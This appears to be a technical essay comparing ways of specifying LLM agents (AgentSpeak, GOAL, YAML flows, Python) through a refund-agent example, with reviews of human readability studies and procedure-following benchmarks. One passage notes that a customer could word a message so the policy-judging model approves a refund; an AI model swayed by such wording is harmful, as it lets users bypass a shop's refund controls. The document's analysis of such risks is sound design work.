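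*Semantics for the Jason Variant of AgentSpeak*, by Bordini and Hübner, formally defines what happens when a goal fails and has no failure plan: the agent drops the whole intention. The *Multiagent Systems* lecture slides by Nebel, Becker-Asano and Wölfl (2014) show the interpreter first searching further down the stack for a goal that has a failure plan. In their example, goal g5 fails, and the interpreter finds a failure plan only for g3, an earlier goal that had led to g5. It runs that plan, and the plan that had needed g3 then continues as if g3 had been achieved.

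This last rule is dangerous around payments. Suppose a plan's body is `!pay(O); !confirm(O)`, and the failure plan for `!pay` only writes a log entry. Writing the entry succeeds, so the failure plan ends normally, and the agent goes on to tell the customer the money is on its way.

### Goals to do and goals to be

The example shows that an AgentSpeak goal can end without the result its name describes. *Agent Programming with Declarative Goals*, in which de Boer, Hindriks and colleagues present GOAL, criticizes earlier agent languages in general for this problem. It distinguishes a goal-to-be, which describes a state to reach, from a goal-to-do, which is a course of action, and claims that earlier languages had only goals-to-do. The commitments of Agent-0, the intentions of AgentSpeak and the goals of a language called 3APL were all built from actions, and so resembled plans.

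The motive for GOAL was partly theoretical. Logicians had developed precise theories of agents whose goals are states to be reached, but nobody could use these theories to prove properties of programs whose goals were plans.

The complaint applies to AgentSpeak even though a developer can write `!refunded(O)`, which looks like a state. The interpreter treats this as a request to run a plan and counts the goal as achieved when the plan's body ends, whether or not the agent then believes `refunded(O)`. It also runs the plan if the agent already believed `refunded(O)`, so the agent could pay the refund a second time.

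Hübner and colleagues answer that a developer can add the missing behaviour without changing the language. Applied to a refund, the core of their pattern is:

```
+!refunded(O) : refunded(O) <- true.
+!refunded(O) : true <- pay_refund(O); ?refunded(O).
```

The upper plan does nothing if the refund has already gone through. The lower plan pays the refund, then tests whether the agent believes it went through, and fails if the agent does not. With these additions, the goal is declarative in the sense that it describes a state.

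So de Boer and colleagues are right about AgentSpeak as Rao defined it, but not about what a developer can build in it. A Jason programmer still has to apply the pattern to every goal that needs it, whereas GOAL has the behaviour built in. Hübner and colleagues wrote a preprocessor that applies such patterns automatically. They also argue that procedural goals are useful in themselves. Their museum robot, for example, has the goal `patrol`, which never becomes true as a belief; the robot patrols until dawn.

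GOAL's developers later made a simpler successor without goals, called Marbel. According to the GOAL project's documentation, Marbel agents have a single database instead of separate beliefs and goals.

### How GOAL selects actions

A GOAL agent has a mental state ⟨Σ, Γ⟩. Σ is the belief base and Γ is the goal base, and both contain statements in the same logical language. The statement `refunded` in the belief base means that the customer has the money. In the goal base, it means that the agent should bring this about. De Boer and colleagues define two basic conditions on the mental state:

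`B φ holds if Σ ⊨ φ`

`G φ holds if φ ∈ Γ`

In GOAL, an agent can't have a goal that it believes is already achieved, and each goal must be possible on its own. Two goals can still conflict, since the agent can achieve one after the other. For example, an agent can have the goals of being at home and being at the cinema, and GOAL doesn't merge them into the impossible goal of being in both places at once. Unless the developer wrote a rule against it, a shop's agent with the goals `refunded` and `replaced` for the same kettle would pursue both, which could be expensive.

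An action rule has the form `φ → do(a)`, where φ combines conditions on beliefs and goals, and a is a single action. If φ holds and the action is possible, the agent may carry it out. Rules have no plan bodies, so the agent returns to its rules after every action. The special actions `adopt` and `drop` add and remove goals.

If several rules apply, the definition allows the agent to choose any of them. It adds only a fairness condition, which requires that the agent never ignore any rule forever.

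GOAL agents follow a policy called blind commitment. They keep a goal until they believe they have achieved it, unless a rule explicitly drops it. When an ordinary action a changes the beliefs from Σ to Σ′, the new goal base is:

`Γ′ = Γ \ { ψ ∈ Γ : Σ′ ⊨ ψ }`

The interpreter removes every goal ψ that follows from the new beliefs, so the developer doesn't have to write a step that marks a goal as finished. The developer also doesn't need a loop that retries after a failure, because the goal remains and the same rules still apply.

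This persistence suits actions that an agent can safely repeat, but a payment isn't one of them. If the bank accepts the refund but the confirmation gets lost, the agent doesn't believe `refunded`. It therefore keeps the goal, the payment rule still applies, and the agent pays again. The Python version has this problem only if the developer adds a retry around `pay_refund`. In GOAL, retrying is the default, so the payment needs an idempotency key.

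### The refund agent as rules

In the AgentSpeak version, the surrounding program has a model read each message. It adds the belief `request(O)` for a refund request and `withdrawn(O)` for a withdrawal, and passes everything else to ordinary support. Each action stores its result as a belief. Besides the reply plans above, the agent needs six plans:

```
// start
+request(O) : true <- !handle(O).

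// sequence
+!handle(O) : true
   <- find_order(O); judge_policy(O); !settle(O); !reply(O).

// approval
+!settle(O) : covered(O) & amount(O, A) & A > 100 & not answer(O, _)
   <- ask_approval(O); !settle(O).

// payment
+!settle(O) : covered(O) & amount(O, A) & (A <= 100 | answer(O, yes))
   <- +paying(O); pay_refund(O).

// no refund
+!settle(O) : true <- true.

// withdrawal
+withdrawn(O) : .intend(handle(O)) & not paying(O)
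   <- .drop_intention(handle(O)); !reply(O).
```

For the $140 kettle, the approval plan applies because the amount is over $100 and no staff answer is stored (the underscore matches any answer). While staff decide, Jason suspends the intention and the agent can work on other cases. Once the answer is stored, the plan adopts `!settle(O)` again. The payment plan then applies if the answer is "yes", and only the no-refund plan applies if it is "no".

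The listing has no plan for a failed payment. If `pay_refund` fails, the agent drops the intention and the customer gets neither a refund nor a reply. Since the interpreter searches the stack for a failure plan, one more plan would cover every such case:

```
-!handle(O) : true <- hand_to_person(O).
```

The GOAL version below is for a single order. It uses the notation of de Boer and colleagues, whose basic language has no variables. The agent starts with the goal `answered`, meaning that the customer has a correct reply.

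```
policy      G(answered) ∧ ¬B(judged)  →  do(judge_policy)

commitment  B(covered) ∧ ¬B(withdrawn ∨ refused)
              →  do(adopt(refunded))

approval    G(refunded) ∧ B(large) ∧ ¬B(asked)
              →  do(ask_approval)

payment     G(refunded) ∧ B(¬large ∨ approved) ∧ ¬B(withdrawn)
              →  do(pay_refund)

release     G(refunded) ∧ B(withdrawn ∨ refused)
              →  do(drop(refunded))

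reply       G(answered) ∧ B(refunded ∨ ¬covered ∨ withdrawn ∨ refused)
              →  do(reply)
```

The signs ∧, ∨ and ¬ mean "and", "or" and "not". The action `judge_policy` looks up the order and stores whether the policy covers it and whether the amount is large, and `reply` contains the whole drafting loop. Staff answers and withdrawals arrive as new beliefs. Later versions of GOAL handle these with separate rules for incoming information.

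The goal `refunded` exists only while a refund is due. The agent adopts it under the commitment rule. Blind commitment removes it after a successful payment, and the release rule removes it if the customer withdraws or staff refuse.

### A withdrawal just before payment

Suppose staff have just approved the $140 refund when the customer writes "never mind, I'll keep it". In the AgentSpeak version, the surrounding program adds the belief `withdrawn(O)`, which creates an event. When the interpreter selects this event, only the withdrawal plan is relevant. Its context condition holds because the agent is still handling the order and hasn't begun to pay. The plan then removes the refund intention and starts a reply.

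According to Jason's *intend* page, the condition `.intend(handle(O))` is true if `handle(O)` appears anywhere in the agent's intentions, so it holds whichever step the refund has reached. `.drop_intention` also removes suspended intentions and creates no failure event, according to Jason's *drop_intention* page. A withdrawal can therefore take effect while staff are still deciding, but the request stays in their queue unless the developer adds an action to cancel it.

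The flow definition needed eight extra edges to end the process on a withdrawal or a cancelled order, one from each of four nodes for each event. The AgentSpeak version needs two plans, one per event, and neither has to change if the shop adds a fraud check. BPMN can achieve the same with an exit around a group of steps, and Python can do so by cancelling a task. AgentSpeak needs no special construct for this because every plan already responds to events.

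Hübner and colleagues have a similar pattern, in which a robot drops the goal of bringing its owner a beer if the owner no longer wants one. The pattern ends the goal as if it had succeeded, so the plan that adopted it continues with its next step. That is fine if the next step is a reply based on the current beliefs, but not if the next step confirms a payment.

The withdrawal plan can run too late because the interpreter takes only one event per cycle. If thirty other events are waiting, the agent may pay before it reaches the withdrawal. Adding `not withdrawn(O)` to the payment plan's context condition helps, since the belief is already stored even if the event is still waiting. But the interpreter tests this condition when it chooses the plan, at least one cycle before the payment, so the agent may still pay if a withdrawal arrives in between.

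GOAL has no such gap because it tests a rule's condition and carries out its action in a single step. Once `withdrawn` is in the belief base, the payment rule no longer applies. The release and reply rules both apply, and the agent can safely run them in either order.

The payment rule needs the condition `¬B(withdrawn)`. Without it, the payment rule and the release rule would both apply after a withdrawal, and GOAL would allow the agent to follow either one. The fairness condition guarantees only that the agent eventually considers the release rule, which could happen after it has already paid.

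Neither language helps while a model is still reading the customer's message, because the belief doesn't exist yet. `pay_refund` must still check for unread messages, as in the other versions.

### An order to be worked out

This flexibility makes it harder to work out what the agent does next. To find out what happens after staff approve a refund, a reader of the Python program looks at the following lines, and a reader of the flow definition follows `next` from `approve` to `inbox`. In the AgentSpeak version, the reader has to find all three plans for `!settle(O)`, work out which beliefs have changed, and test each context condition, and in the GOAL version, the reader has to test all six rules.

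The `handle` plan in the AgentSpeak program specifies part of the order, but another part depends on where the plans appear in the file. The no-refund plan has no condition and works only because Jason tries it last. If a developer moved it above the payment plan, the agent would never pay a refund, even though the text of each plan would be unchanged.

In GOAL, the position of a rule gives no order in the original definition, so the conditions have to do all the work, and a plausible condition can be wrong. A developer might write the reply rule more simply:

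`G(answered) ∧ B(judged) ∧ ¬G(refunded) → do(reply)`

This sends the reply once the policy decision is made and no refund is outstanding. But just after the model decides that the policy covers the kettle, the agent hasn't yet adopted the goal `refunded`, so the commitment rule and the reply rule both apply. If the agent runs the reply rule first, the customer gets a reply that doesn't mention a refund, and the agent pays afterwards. Each rule looks reasonable alone, so a reader has to consider both to find the fault.

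The GOAL rules mention eight beliefs, each of which is either stored or not, so there are 2⁸ = 256 combinations. Most of these, such as an approval that nobody asked for, can't occur, but the reader has to work out which ones can. Léveillé (2025), in *Generating Plans for Belief-Desire-Intention (BDI) Agents Using Alternating-Time Temporal Logic (ATL)*, calls writing AgentSpeak plans by hand tedious and highly error-prone. Léveillé's tool generates the plans, covering every combination of values that an agent may be uncertain about.

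Some questions are easier to answer from rules than from a flow definition. If only the payment rule contains `pay_refund`, a reader can find out when the agent may pay by reading that rule, which includes the requirement that large payments be approved. In the flow definition, the reader has to check every route that leads to `pay`.

De Boer and colleagues use an agent that buys two books online to illustrate the freedom that rules allow. Its four rules leave open which book it finds first and whether it pays for them together. The GOAL project presents this freedom as an advantage, because a learning method or a planner can choose among the permitted actions. But the agent must still find each book, put it in the cart and pay for it in that order, since each rule's condition holds only after an earlier action.

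The refund agent leaves even fewer choices open. Its beliefs `judged` and `asked` mainly stop it from repeating steps. A Python program doesn't need them, because its current position in the code records which steps are done.

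## Legibility to human readers

Legibility is how accurately and quickly a given reader can answer questions about an agent's behaviour from the specification alone. It depends on the reader and the question as well as the notation. A support manager may understand the refund prompt but not the Python program. A programmer may see at once what the program does after staff approve a refund, but need several minutes to list every condition for a payment. To measure legibility, a researcher has to give people questions with known answers and record their errors and how long they take.

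People may prefer a notation because they read it best, because they are used to it, or because it suits what they expect to build, so asking which one they prefer does not measure legibility. Practice makes almost any notation easier to read, so an experiment that compares two notations needs readers with similar practice in both. Otherwise, its results may only reflect their training.

### Four questions about the refund agent

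All versions of the refund agent follow roughly the same procedure, but the answer to a given question is easier to find in some listings than in others.

| Question | Most direct | Least direct |
|---|---|---|
| What happens after staff approve a refund? | Flow: the `next` line of `approve` | GOAL: all six rules |
| Under what conditions does the agent pay? | GOAL: the payment and commitment rules | Flow: back from `pay` through four nodes |
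| What text does the model receive when it judges the policy? | Flow: the template in `decide` | AgentSpeak and GOAL: hidden behind `judge_policy` |
| What if the customer withdraws? | AgentSpeak: the plan for `+withdrawn(O)` | Flow and Python: one check, whose position matters |

In Python, the approval call is inside the condition `order.amount > 100 and not ask_approval(order)`. To see what happens after an approval, the reader has to work out that the approval makes this condition false and that Python then tests the next `elif`.

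GOAL's payment rule leaves out the policy, which the reader has to look up in the commitment rule. In the flow, a reader tracing back from `pay` has to notice that the last edge from `decide` applies only if the two above it don't. The Python program is somewhere in between. The payment is in the final `else`, so the reader has to negate the conditions above it, but these are only a few lines away.

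The Python prompt for the policy decision is almost as easy to find as the flow's template. However, the finished prompt appears only in the trace of a run, not in any of the listings.

Readers seem able to answer most of these questions from the prompt-only version, since it describes the steps in order and ends with a sentence about withdrawals. But no program enforces those steps, so a reader may correctly understand from the prompt that staff approve every large payment and still be wrong about what the agent does.

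### The AgentSPEX user study

Wang and colleagues compared AgentSPEX, their YAML language, with LangGraph in an online survey of 23 people. Nearly all had programmed before, but their experience of building agents varied. Each participant saw two workflows with the same behaviour, one in AgentSPEX and one in LangGraph, with the framework names hidden.

Survey participants first answered a question about their experience and another about what task the workflows carried out. They then gave four preferences: which version was easier to read and understand, which approach would be easier for starting a new workflow from scratch, which made the prompts easier to find and understand, and which they would choose for a complex workflow with many steps. Finally, they described the main advantages and weaknesses of each approach.

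Participants generally favoured AgentSPEX for reading, finding the prompts and starting a new workflow, but most preferred LangGraph for complex workflows. In their comments, they called AgentSPEX "accessible to non-coders" and LangGraph "customizable" and "more rigorous".

Wang and colleagues conclude that AgentSPEX is more interpretable, but they report only stated preferences. The survey's only comprehension question was the one about the task, and they give no results for it. It was also easy, because a reader could answer it from the wording of the prompts without following any branches. They report no reading times, and each participant saw only one pair of workflows.

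They also don't give counts. "Most" of 23 people could be as few as 12, and if everyone had answered by coin toss, there would be a majority for LangGraph half the time. Only a split of 17 to 6 or wider would reach the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

The preference for LangGraph in complex work is a prediction about workflows the participants hadn't seen. Wang and colleagues respond by pointing to their demonstration agents, which carry out long research tasks. Those agents show that AgentSPEX can run complex workflows, but they don't show whether people can read those workflows.

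### The match-mismatch hypothesis

Psychologists of programming have measured accuracy and time since the 1970s, mostly with small programs. Much of their work concerns the difference between two ways of writing a decision. The refund agent's approval rule can take the form of nested conditions:

```
if covered:
    if large:
        if approved: pay
        not approved: refuse
    not large: pay
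not covered: refuse
```

It can also be a list of actions, each with its conditions:

```
pay:    if covered and (approved or not large)
refuse: if not covered or (large and not approved)
```

A forward question is about which action follows from given conditions, such as what the agent does with a large, covered refund that staff have turned down. To answer it in the nested version, the reader follows one path down. A backward question is about which conditions lead to a given action, such as when the agent pays. The answer is one line in the list, but in the nested version the reader has to find both places that contain `pay` and collect the conditions above each.

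According to the match-mismatch hypothesis, people do best when the structure of the notation fits the question. With t for the average time to answer, it predicts:

`t(nested, forward) + t(list, backward) < t(nested, backward) + t(list, forward)`

This can hold even if one notation is faster for both kinds of question, or if backward questions are harder in both notations.

The hypothesis grew out of experiments that Green reported in *Conditional program statements and their comprehensibility to professional programmers* (1977). Professional programmers read short programs in three notations: jumps, ordinary nesting with `else`, and nesting that repeated the condition, with `not approved` in place of `else`. On forward questions, both nested notations were slightly faster than jumps. On backward questions, the notation that repeated the condition was 15% faster than jumps and 7% faster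 than ordinary nesting, although the programmers had never seen it. The final `else` in the refund program also leaves its condition unstated, so a comment that restates the conditions for payment might help.

*Programming Paradigms, Information Types and Graphical Representations* (Good, 1999) describes how Gilmore and Green (1984) then tested three explanations. The first was that some notations are awkward for every task. The second was that readers translate every program into the same mental form, and some notations are easier to translate than others. If either were right, one notation should be better for both forward and backward questions. The third, the match-mismatch hypothesis, was that performance depends on the match between notation and question. Gilmore and Green compared a procedural notation built from if-then structures with a "declarative" one that resembled a list of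 condition-action rules, and the results largely supported the third explanation. *When Visual Programs are Harder to Read than Textual Programs* (Green and Petre, 1992) summarises the finding as relatively better access to backward information in the backward notation.

A specification is "declarative" here if it states each action with its conditions, as GOAL's rules do, whether or not it is a data file. The refund flow and the Python program are both procedural, because each gives a sequence of tests that leads to actions. The hypothesis therefore predicts a clear difference between the flow and the GOAL rules, but gives little reason to expect that people will follow the order of steps better in YAML than in Python.

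### Text and diagrams

Many flow products, including AgentSPEX, can display a flow as a diagram. Vendors often present this as an aid to people who don't program, though the experimental results are less encouraging.

Green, Petre and Bellamy (1991) tested LabVIEW, a visual language for measurement and control in which programs look like circuit diagrams. *Visual Depiction of Decision Statements* (Kiper, Auernheimer and Ames, 1997) describes the participants as five people with at least six months' experience of LabVIEW. Each answered 16 questions about small decisions, half shown as text and half as LabVIEW diagrams, with forward and backward questions for each notation. Participants took about twice as long with the diagrams as with the text (Blackwell, Whitley and colleagues, *Cognitive Factors in Programming with Diagrams*). The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.002). The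 fit between notation and question also mattered (p = 0.028), but less than the experimenters had expected.

Five people is a very small sample, so Kiper and colleagues repeated the experiment with nine programmers who had little or no experience of LabVIEW. The mean response times were:

| Notation | Form | Mean time |
|---|---|---|
| List of actions | Text | 57 seconds |
| Nested conditions | Text | 67 seconds |
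| Nested boxes | Diagram | 107 seconds |
| Wires and logic gates | Diagram | 193 seconds |

The results exclude a tenth programmer who had great trouble with the diagrams, so the full gap between text and diagrams was probably larger. Technical staff who weren't programmers also read text faster, though diagrams slowed them down less.

Kiper and colleagues then changed the wiring diagram so that clicking on an outcome highlighted the wires leading to it. In a new group of nine programmers, this feature cut the mean time by almost half, from 193 seconds to 104 after adjusting for the group's faster general speed (92 before the adjustment). An editor for agent flows could likewise highlight every route to `pay` when a reader clicks on it, in a YAML file as well as a diagram.

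Agent flows show the order of steps, as flowcharts do, whereas LabVIEW diagrams show how data moves. Flowcharts have done better than LabVIEW diagrams. Blackwell and colleagues describe an experiment by Scanlan (1989) in which programming students answered questions about conditional logic faster and more accurately from flowcharts than from pseudocode, an informal text version of a program. Curtis and colleagues (1989) tested nine documentation formats on professional Fortran programmers. A branching layout helped in some tasks that depended on the order of steps, but plain sequential text in a restricted vocabulary was as good or better for most tasks. Ordinary prose was the worst format for most tasks, which is a reason to doubt that a prompt in plain English is easy to read just because its readers know the language.

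The evidence for the match-mismatch hypothesis is mixed for diagrams. Moher and colleagues (1993) reused the questions from the LabVIEW experiment to test Petri nets and equivalent text, and the hypothesis held only for the text. Readers answered backward questions faster than forward ones with all three kinds of net, including one designed for forward reading. They were also slower with two of the three kinds than with the equivalent text. Menzies (1998) reports in *Evaluation Issues for Visual Programming Languages* that Moher and colleagues concluded that no single notation is best for every task, even on the same program.

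Length may explain some of the disagreement. Chattratichart and Kuljis (2001), in *Some Evidence for Graphical Readership, Paradigm Preference, and the Match-Mismatch Conjecture*, tested diagrams that show the order of steps. On a short program, 21 students took about as long to answer forward questions as backward ones. On a longer program, which required scrolling, 60 students took longer on backward questions in all five layouts. Chattratichart and Kuljis suggest that a good layout makes up for a poor fit when the diagram is short, and they count the result from the longer program as support for the hypothesis. But all their programs had a forward structure, so the result could also mean that backward questions about long programs are harder in any notation. In either case, a reader who can trace `pay` back through the 12 nodes of the refund flow may struggle to do the same in a flow of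 80.

People who work with diagrams can still be enthusiastic about them. Blackwell and colleagues cite Baroth and Hartsough (1995), who had two teams spend three months building the same system, one in LabVIEW and one in the textual language C. The LabVIEW team got much further. Baroth and Hartsough attributed this to better communication with customers, who were engineers and scientists used to circuit diagrams. This is consistent with the reading times, since familiar symbols can help a customer join a discussion even if a programmer answers questions faster from text.

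### Constraints and flowcharts

Fahland and colleagues applied these ideas to business processes, and Pichler, Weber and colleagues tested them in *Imperative versus Declarative Process Modeling Languages* (2012). They created four pairs of equivalent models. Each pair had a BPMN flowchart and a model in ConDec, a graphical notation for constraints like those in Declare, so "declarative" in the title refers to constraints. They labelled the activities with random letters to prevent guessing.

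In the experiment, 27 students each read two flowcharts and two constraint models. For each model, they answered four sequential questions, about what comes directly before or after an activity, and four circumstantial questions, about which combinations of events make something possible. The researchers expected students to do better with flowcharts on the sequential questions and with constraint models on the circumstantial ones.

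| Model | Questions | Mean score out of 4 | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | Sequential | 3.26 | 1.91 minutes |
| Flowchart | Circumstantial | 2.87 | 2.06 minutes |
| Constraints | Sequential | 2.61 | 2.21 minutes |
| Constraints | Circumstantial | 2.44 | 2.79 minutes |

The students did better with flowcharts on both kinds of question, averaging 3.06 against 2.53 with constraints (p = 0.001), and they were also faster (p = 0.002). The predicted interaction did not appear. Accuracy scores for the two matched combinations add up to 5.70 and those for the two mismatched ones to 5.48, a small difference in the predicted direction but well within chance (p = 0.45). Students were slower with the matched combinations.

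One possible reason is that constraints differ from the action lists in Green's experiments. The line for `pay` in an action list contains all the conditions for paying. A constraint such as "never pay before approval" contains only one, so the reader has to combine it with every other constraint that mentions payment to find out whether payment is possible. GOAL's payment rule is closer to an action list, so the students' poor results with constraints don't necessarily apply to it.

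Pichler and colleagues stress another reason, that the students knew flowcharts fairly well but had little or no experience with constraints. They also found signs that the students got better with constraints during the experiment.

Good's thesis shows how strongly training can affect what readers notice. In one experiment, 74 students read short programs in Prolog, a language whose programs consist of logical facts and rules. They did best on questions about the order of steps, which the notation should have made hard to follow. Their mean score on these was 4.49 out of 5, against 2.84 for questions about how data moves through the program. All but four of the students already knew a procedural language, though Good points out that the questions about order may also have needed fewer steps to answer. In a later experiment with two small visual languages, participants did better when the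 notation suited the question, despite their bias towards procedural programs.

Haisjackl and Zugal (2015) found that participants made more errors, took longer and reported more mental effort when they read constraints in a textual notation than when they read them in diagrams. The study tried text because earlier research had found that people misread constraint diagrams, since some of the symbols mean something else in flowcharts. The LabVIEW result was the opposite, so neither text nor diagrams are always easier to read.

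None of these experiments compared a YAML flow with an equivalent Python program. The design by Pichler and colleagues would suit such a test well, using pairs of equivalent agents in two sizes, forward and backward questions, and readers with equal practice in both notations. The test would also need questions about prompts, since the programs in the older experiments contained no instructions to a model. Participants in the AgentSPEX study favoured its notation for prompts. This difference may well be real, because a large Python program can assemble a prompt from pieces in several places.

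### What a reviewer learns from a flow

A reviewer deciding whether to deploy the refund agent can see from the 12-node flow how payments are limited and where a customer could influence the decision. The only edge to `pay` comes from `withdrawal`, and a refund above $100 can reach `pay` only if it first passes through `approve`. So whatever the model answers, one run pays at most $100 without staff approval, as long as the engine and the functions work as intended. The template in `decide` contains `{{message}}`, so the model that judges the claim receives the customer's own words, and a customer can try to word the message so that the model answers "yes".

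But the reviewer can't learn from the flow how often that would succeed. The `decide` node restricts the model to "yes", "no" and "unclear", and the edges show what follows each answer. The flow doesn't show which answer the model will give for a kettle that arrived broken after 31 days. The reviewer needs traces or tests to find that out.

This gap widens when a step gives the model tools. A developer could write the whole refund agent as one open-ended node:

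```yaml
start: handle
nodes:
  handle:
    agent: "Handle this refund request. {{policy}} {{message}}"
    tools: [find_order, ask_approval, pay_refund, send_reply]
    max_calls: 10
```

A reader can answer almost none of the four questions from this file, because the model's output determines when the agent pays and what happens after an approval or a withdrawal. The file is short, though, and hardly anyone would misread it. People surveyed would probably rate it easier to read than the 12-node flow.

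The number of different runs that each version allows makes the contrast clearer. In the 12-node flow, one path leads to ordinary support. Six paths lead to the first draft, two of them through `pay`, and each can end in five ways, with the reply sent after one, two, three or four drafts or with a person taking over. That makes:

`1 + 6 × 5 = 31`

In the single-node flow, the model can make up to ten calls to four tools in any order, so the number of possible sequences is:

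`4⁰ + 4¹ + … + 4¹⁰ = 1,398,101`

The reviewer can still infer from the tool list that the agent can't close a customer's account, and from the limit that it can't run forever. But the file allows ten payments in a row.

A step's tool list is a useful guide to what the model can do only if the tools are narrow. The sandbox in which AgentSPEX runs its workflows offers more than 50 tools, including code execution and a browser. If a node called `check_citations` can run any code, it could change files or visit websites, and a reviewer could not tell this from its place in the diagram. AgentSPEX lets the developer restrict the tools and cap the number of calls, so a reviewer should check those settings before relying on the diagram.

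Names can also mislead a reviewer. Pichler and colleagues used random letters, and Good gave programs meaningless names, so that readers would have to rely on the structure. In a real flow, a name like `ask_approval` makes reading much faster, but the function it refers to is defined outside the flow. If that function treats an hour without an answer as a "yes", large refunds go out overnight without anyone approving them, even though every edge in the flow is correct.

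## How well language models follow and write each form

A developer may ask a language model to follow a specification, write one, or edit and answer questions about an existing one. A notation that helps with one of these tasks may not help with the others. In the prompt-only refund agent, the model follows the procedure in its context. A developer who wants a flow or a Python program may ask a coding agent to write it. Later, someone may ask a model to add a fraud check or work out whether the agent can ever pay twice.

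How well a model follows a notation matters only if the model receives the specification. When an engine runs the refund flow, the model that judges the policy receives the prompt from `decide` and nothing about the other eleven nodes, so writing the flow in XML would not change its judgement.

### Following a procedure in three formats

*FlowBench* (Xiao, Ma and colleagues, 2024) gave models the same procedures in different formats. Its 51 scenarios come from jobs such as hotel reception and apartment management. The text version was an ordinary document, and the code version was Python-style pseudocode. The flowchart version used Mermaid, a text notation for diagrams, so the model received text, not an image. GPT-4 converted the documents into the other two formats, and people checked the results. In a fourth condition, the model had tools but no procedure.

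In one test, the model was given the start of a correct conversation and had to choose the next action. In another, the model handled a whole conversation with a simulated customer, and GPT-4 Turbo judged whether it had met all the customer's goals. The first column below is an F1 score, which combines the share of the model's tool calls that were correct with the share of required calls that it made. The other columns give the share of conversations that succeeded.

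| Format | Next tool call, GPT-4o | Conversation, GPT-4o | Conversation, GPT-4 Turbo | Conversation, GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No procedure | 66.3 | 35.1% | 31.9% | 29.8% |
| Text | 69.1 | 41.7% | 41.5% | 37.0% |
| Code | 69.0 | 43.2% | 37.8% | 31.3% |
| Flowchart | 75.5 | 42.7% | 40.6% | 34.9% |

Flowcharts were clearly the best format for choosing the next tool call, but not over whole conversations, where code was best with GPT-4o and text was best with the two older models. Giving GPT-4o a procedure in any of the three formats raised its score by at least 6.6 points over no procedure, and the formats differed by at most 1.5 points. Even if all 536 conversations in the benchmark counted towards each figure, the standard error would be about 2 points. Code helped the weakest model least. Giving GPT-4 Turbo all three formats at once raised its success rate to 45.3%.

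Xiao and colleagues recommend flowcharts partly because people can edit them easily, but they didn't test this with people. The tested models date from 2024 or earlier, so a success rate of 43% doesn't show how often a current model would complete such a conversation. The finding that having the procedure matters more than its format is more likely to still hold.

### Format and enforcement are separate choices

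A developer can change the format of a procedure without changing whether a program enforces it. *FlowBench* compared formats without enforcing the procedures. Wang and colleagues used AgentSPEX to compare one workflow, in the same YAML notation, with and without enforcement.

In the first condition, the model got all the necessary information in one prompt, without a workflow. In the second, the prompt also contained the AgentSPEX workflow, and the model could freely interpret it and call tools. In the third, the engine ran the workflow step by step. The model was GPT-5, except on WritingBench, where it was Claude Sonnet 4.5.

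| Benchmark | Questions | No workflow | Workflow in the prompt | Workflow enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELAIPBench (AI research papers) | 403 | 37.2% | 33.8% | 43.7% |
| ChemBench | 90 | 78.9% | 77.8% | 83.3% |
| SciBench (chemistry) | 213 | 85.9% | 87.8% | 90.6% |
| StemEZ (physical chemistry) | 216 | 82.9% | 84.7% | 86.6% |
| WritingBench | 120 | 79.9% | 80.3% | 81.0% |

On ELAIPBench, enforcing the workflow raised the score by 9.9 points over the same workflow without enforcement, nearly three times the standard error of the difference. The other gains are small. On ChemBench, enforcement raised accuracy from 77.8% to 83.3%, or from 70 correct answers to 75. The stronger baseline there was the one without a workflow, and the gain over it was 4.4 points, not the 5.5 that Wang and colleagues report. Enforcement added six correct answers on SciBench and four on StemEZ.

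Pasting the workflow into the prompt lowered the score on two benchmarks and raised it slightly on three. Wang and colleagues suggest that the scores fell because the model had to interpret the workflow and reason about the problem at the same time. That may be so, but the larger drop, 3.4 points on ELAIPBench, is only about one standard error.

The engine affected the context of each model call as well as the order of the steps. An AgentSPEX `task` starts with a fresh context, so the enforced version could give each call only the material for its step, while the model with the pasted workflow kept its whole history in context. Wang and colleagues mention this as a possible cause of the larger gains. Testing an enforced version that passed on the full history would show how much of the 9.9 points came from enforcement alone.

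Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026), in *POLICYGUIDE*, varied both the format and which component tracks the procedure. They used τ²-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves simulated customers under a written company policy. A model compiled each policy into a workflow graph. In some versions, a second model call, the verifier, read the conversation before each of the agent's replies, identified the first unmet requirement, and gave the agent its next step. The figures give the share of tasks GPT 5.4 completed in all four attempts.

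| Domain | Tasks | Agent alone | Agent with the graph in its prompt | Verifier with the policy text | Verifier with the graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 50 | 46.0% | 48.0% | 52.0% | 62.0% |
| Retail | 40 | 57.5% | 35.0% | 57.5% | 72.5% |
| Telecom | 40 | 25.0% | 32.5% | 35.0% | 67.5% |

When the agent had to follow the graph by itself, the graph helped slightly in two domains, but in retail the agent completed nine fewer of the 40 tasks. When progress was tracked by a verifier, a model call whose only job was to find the current position, the graph was better than the policy text in every domain, most of all in telecom, where 54% of the policy's requirements concern order. The format therefore mattered mainly for the verifier.

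On the full set of 114 retail tasks, the verifier with the graph scored 61.4% against 59.6% for the agent alone, a difference that could be due to chance. The verifier also costs about $0.40 per conversation. The program blocks the first unauthorised change to customer data after each customer message, but allows the call if the agent immediately repeats it. A shop would therefore still need a check inside `pay_refund`.

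### Showing the state, giving directives and refusing actions

A program that knows where a task stands can show this to the model, tell it what to do, or block wrong actions. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (Zhang, Kweon and Han, 2026) compares these options in simulated procurement projects. A user first gives the agent a plan with, say, ten steps. Over 44 turns, the user asks for steps out of order, cancels one, and sometimes mentions a finished step again. The agent must carry out each step exactly once, unless the user orders it redone, and must refuse any step that has been cancelled or is missing prerequisites.

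The agent carries out a step by writing a line with the step's code and the number of the current request. A program can therefore score the run without a model as judge, and an episode counts as a success only if it contains no mistake at all. The four versions were:

- **Transcript:** the model receives only the plan and the conversation.
- **Checklist:** it also receives the exact status of every step at each turn.
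- **Directives:** a model call matches the request to a step, a program looks up the step's status, and the agent receives an instruction such as "already done".
- **Enforcement:** the agent receives the same directives, and the program refuses any action that the recorded state forbids.

For ten-step plans, with 128 episodes per figure, the success rates were:

| Version | Qwen3.6-35B | Qwen3-235B | Qwen3-235B with reasoning |
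|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript | 25% | 38% | 80% |
| Checklist | 32% | 55% | 80% |
| Directives | 68% | 84% | 88% |
| Enforcement | 98% | 98% | 95% |

An accurate checklist helped surprisingly little. In one episode, the model wrote that a step was "already marked DONE in the checklist" and then did it again. The same error in the refund agent would be a second payment when `payment` was already in the context. Models without reasoning did better when they kept their own list. This raised Qwen3-235B's success rate from 55% to 70%, although nothing checked the list for errors.

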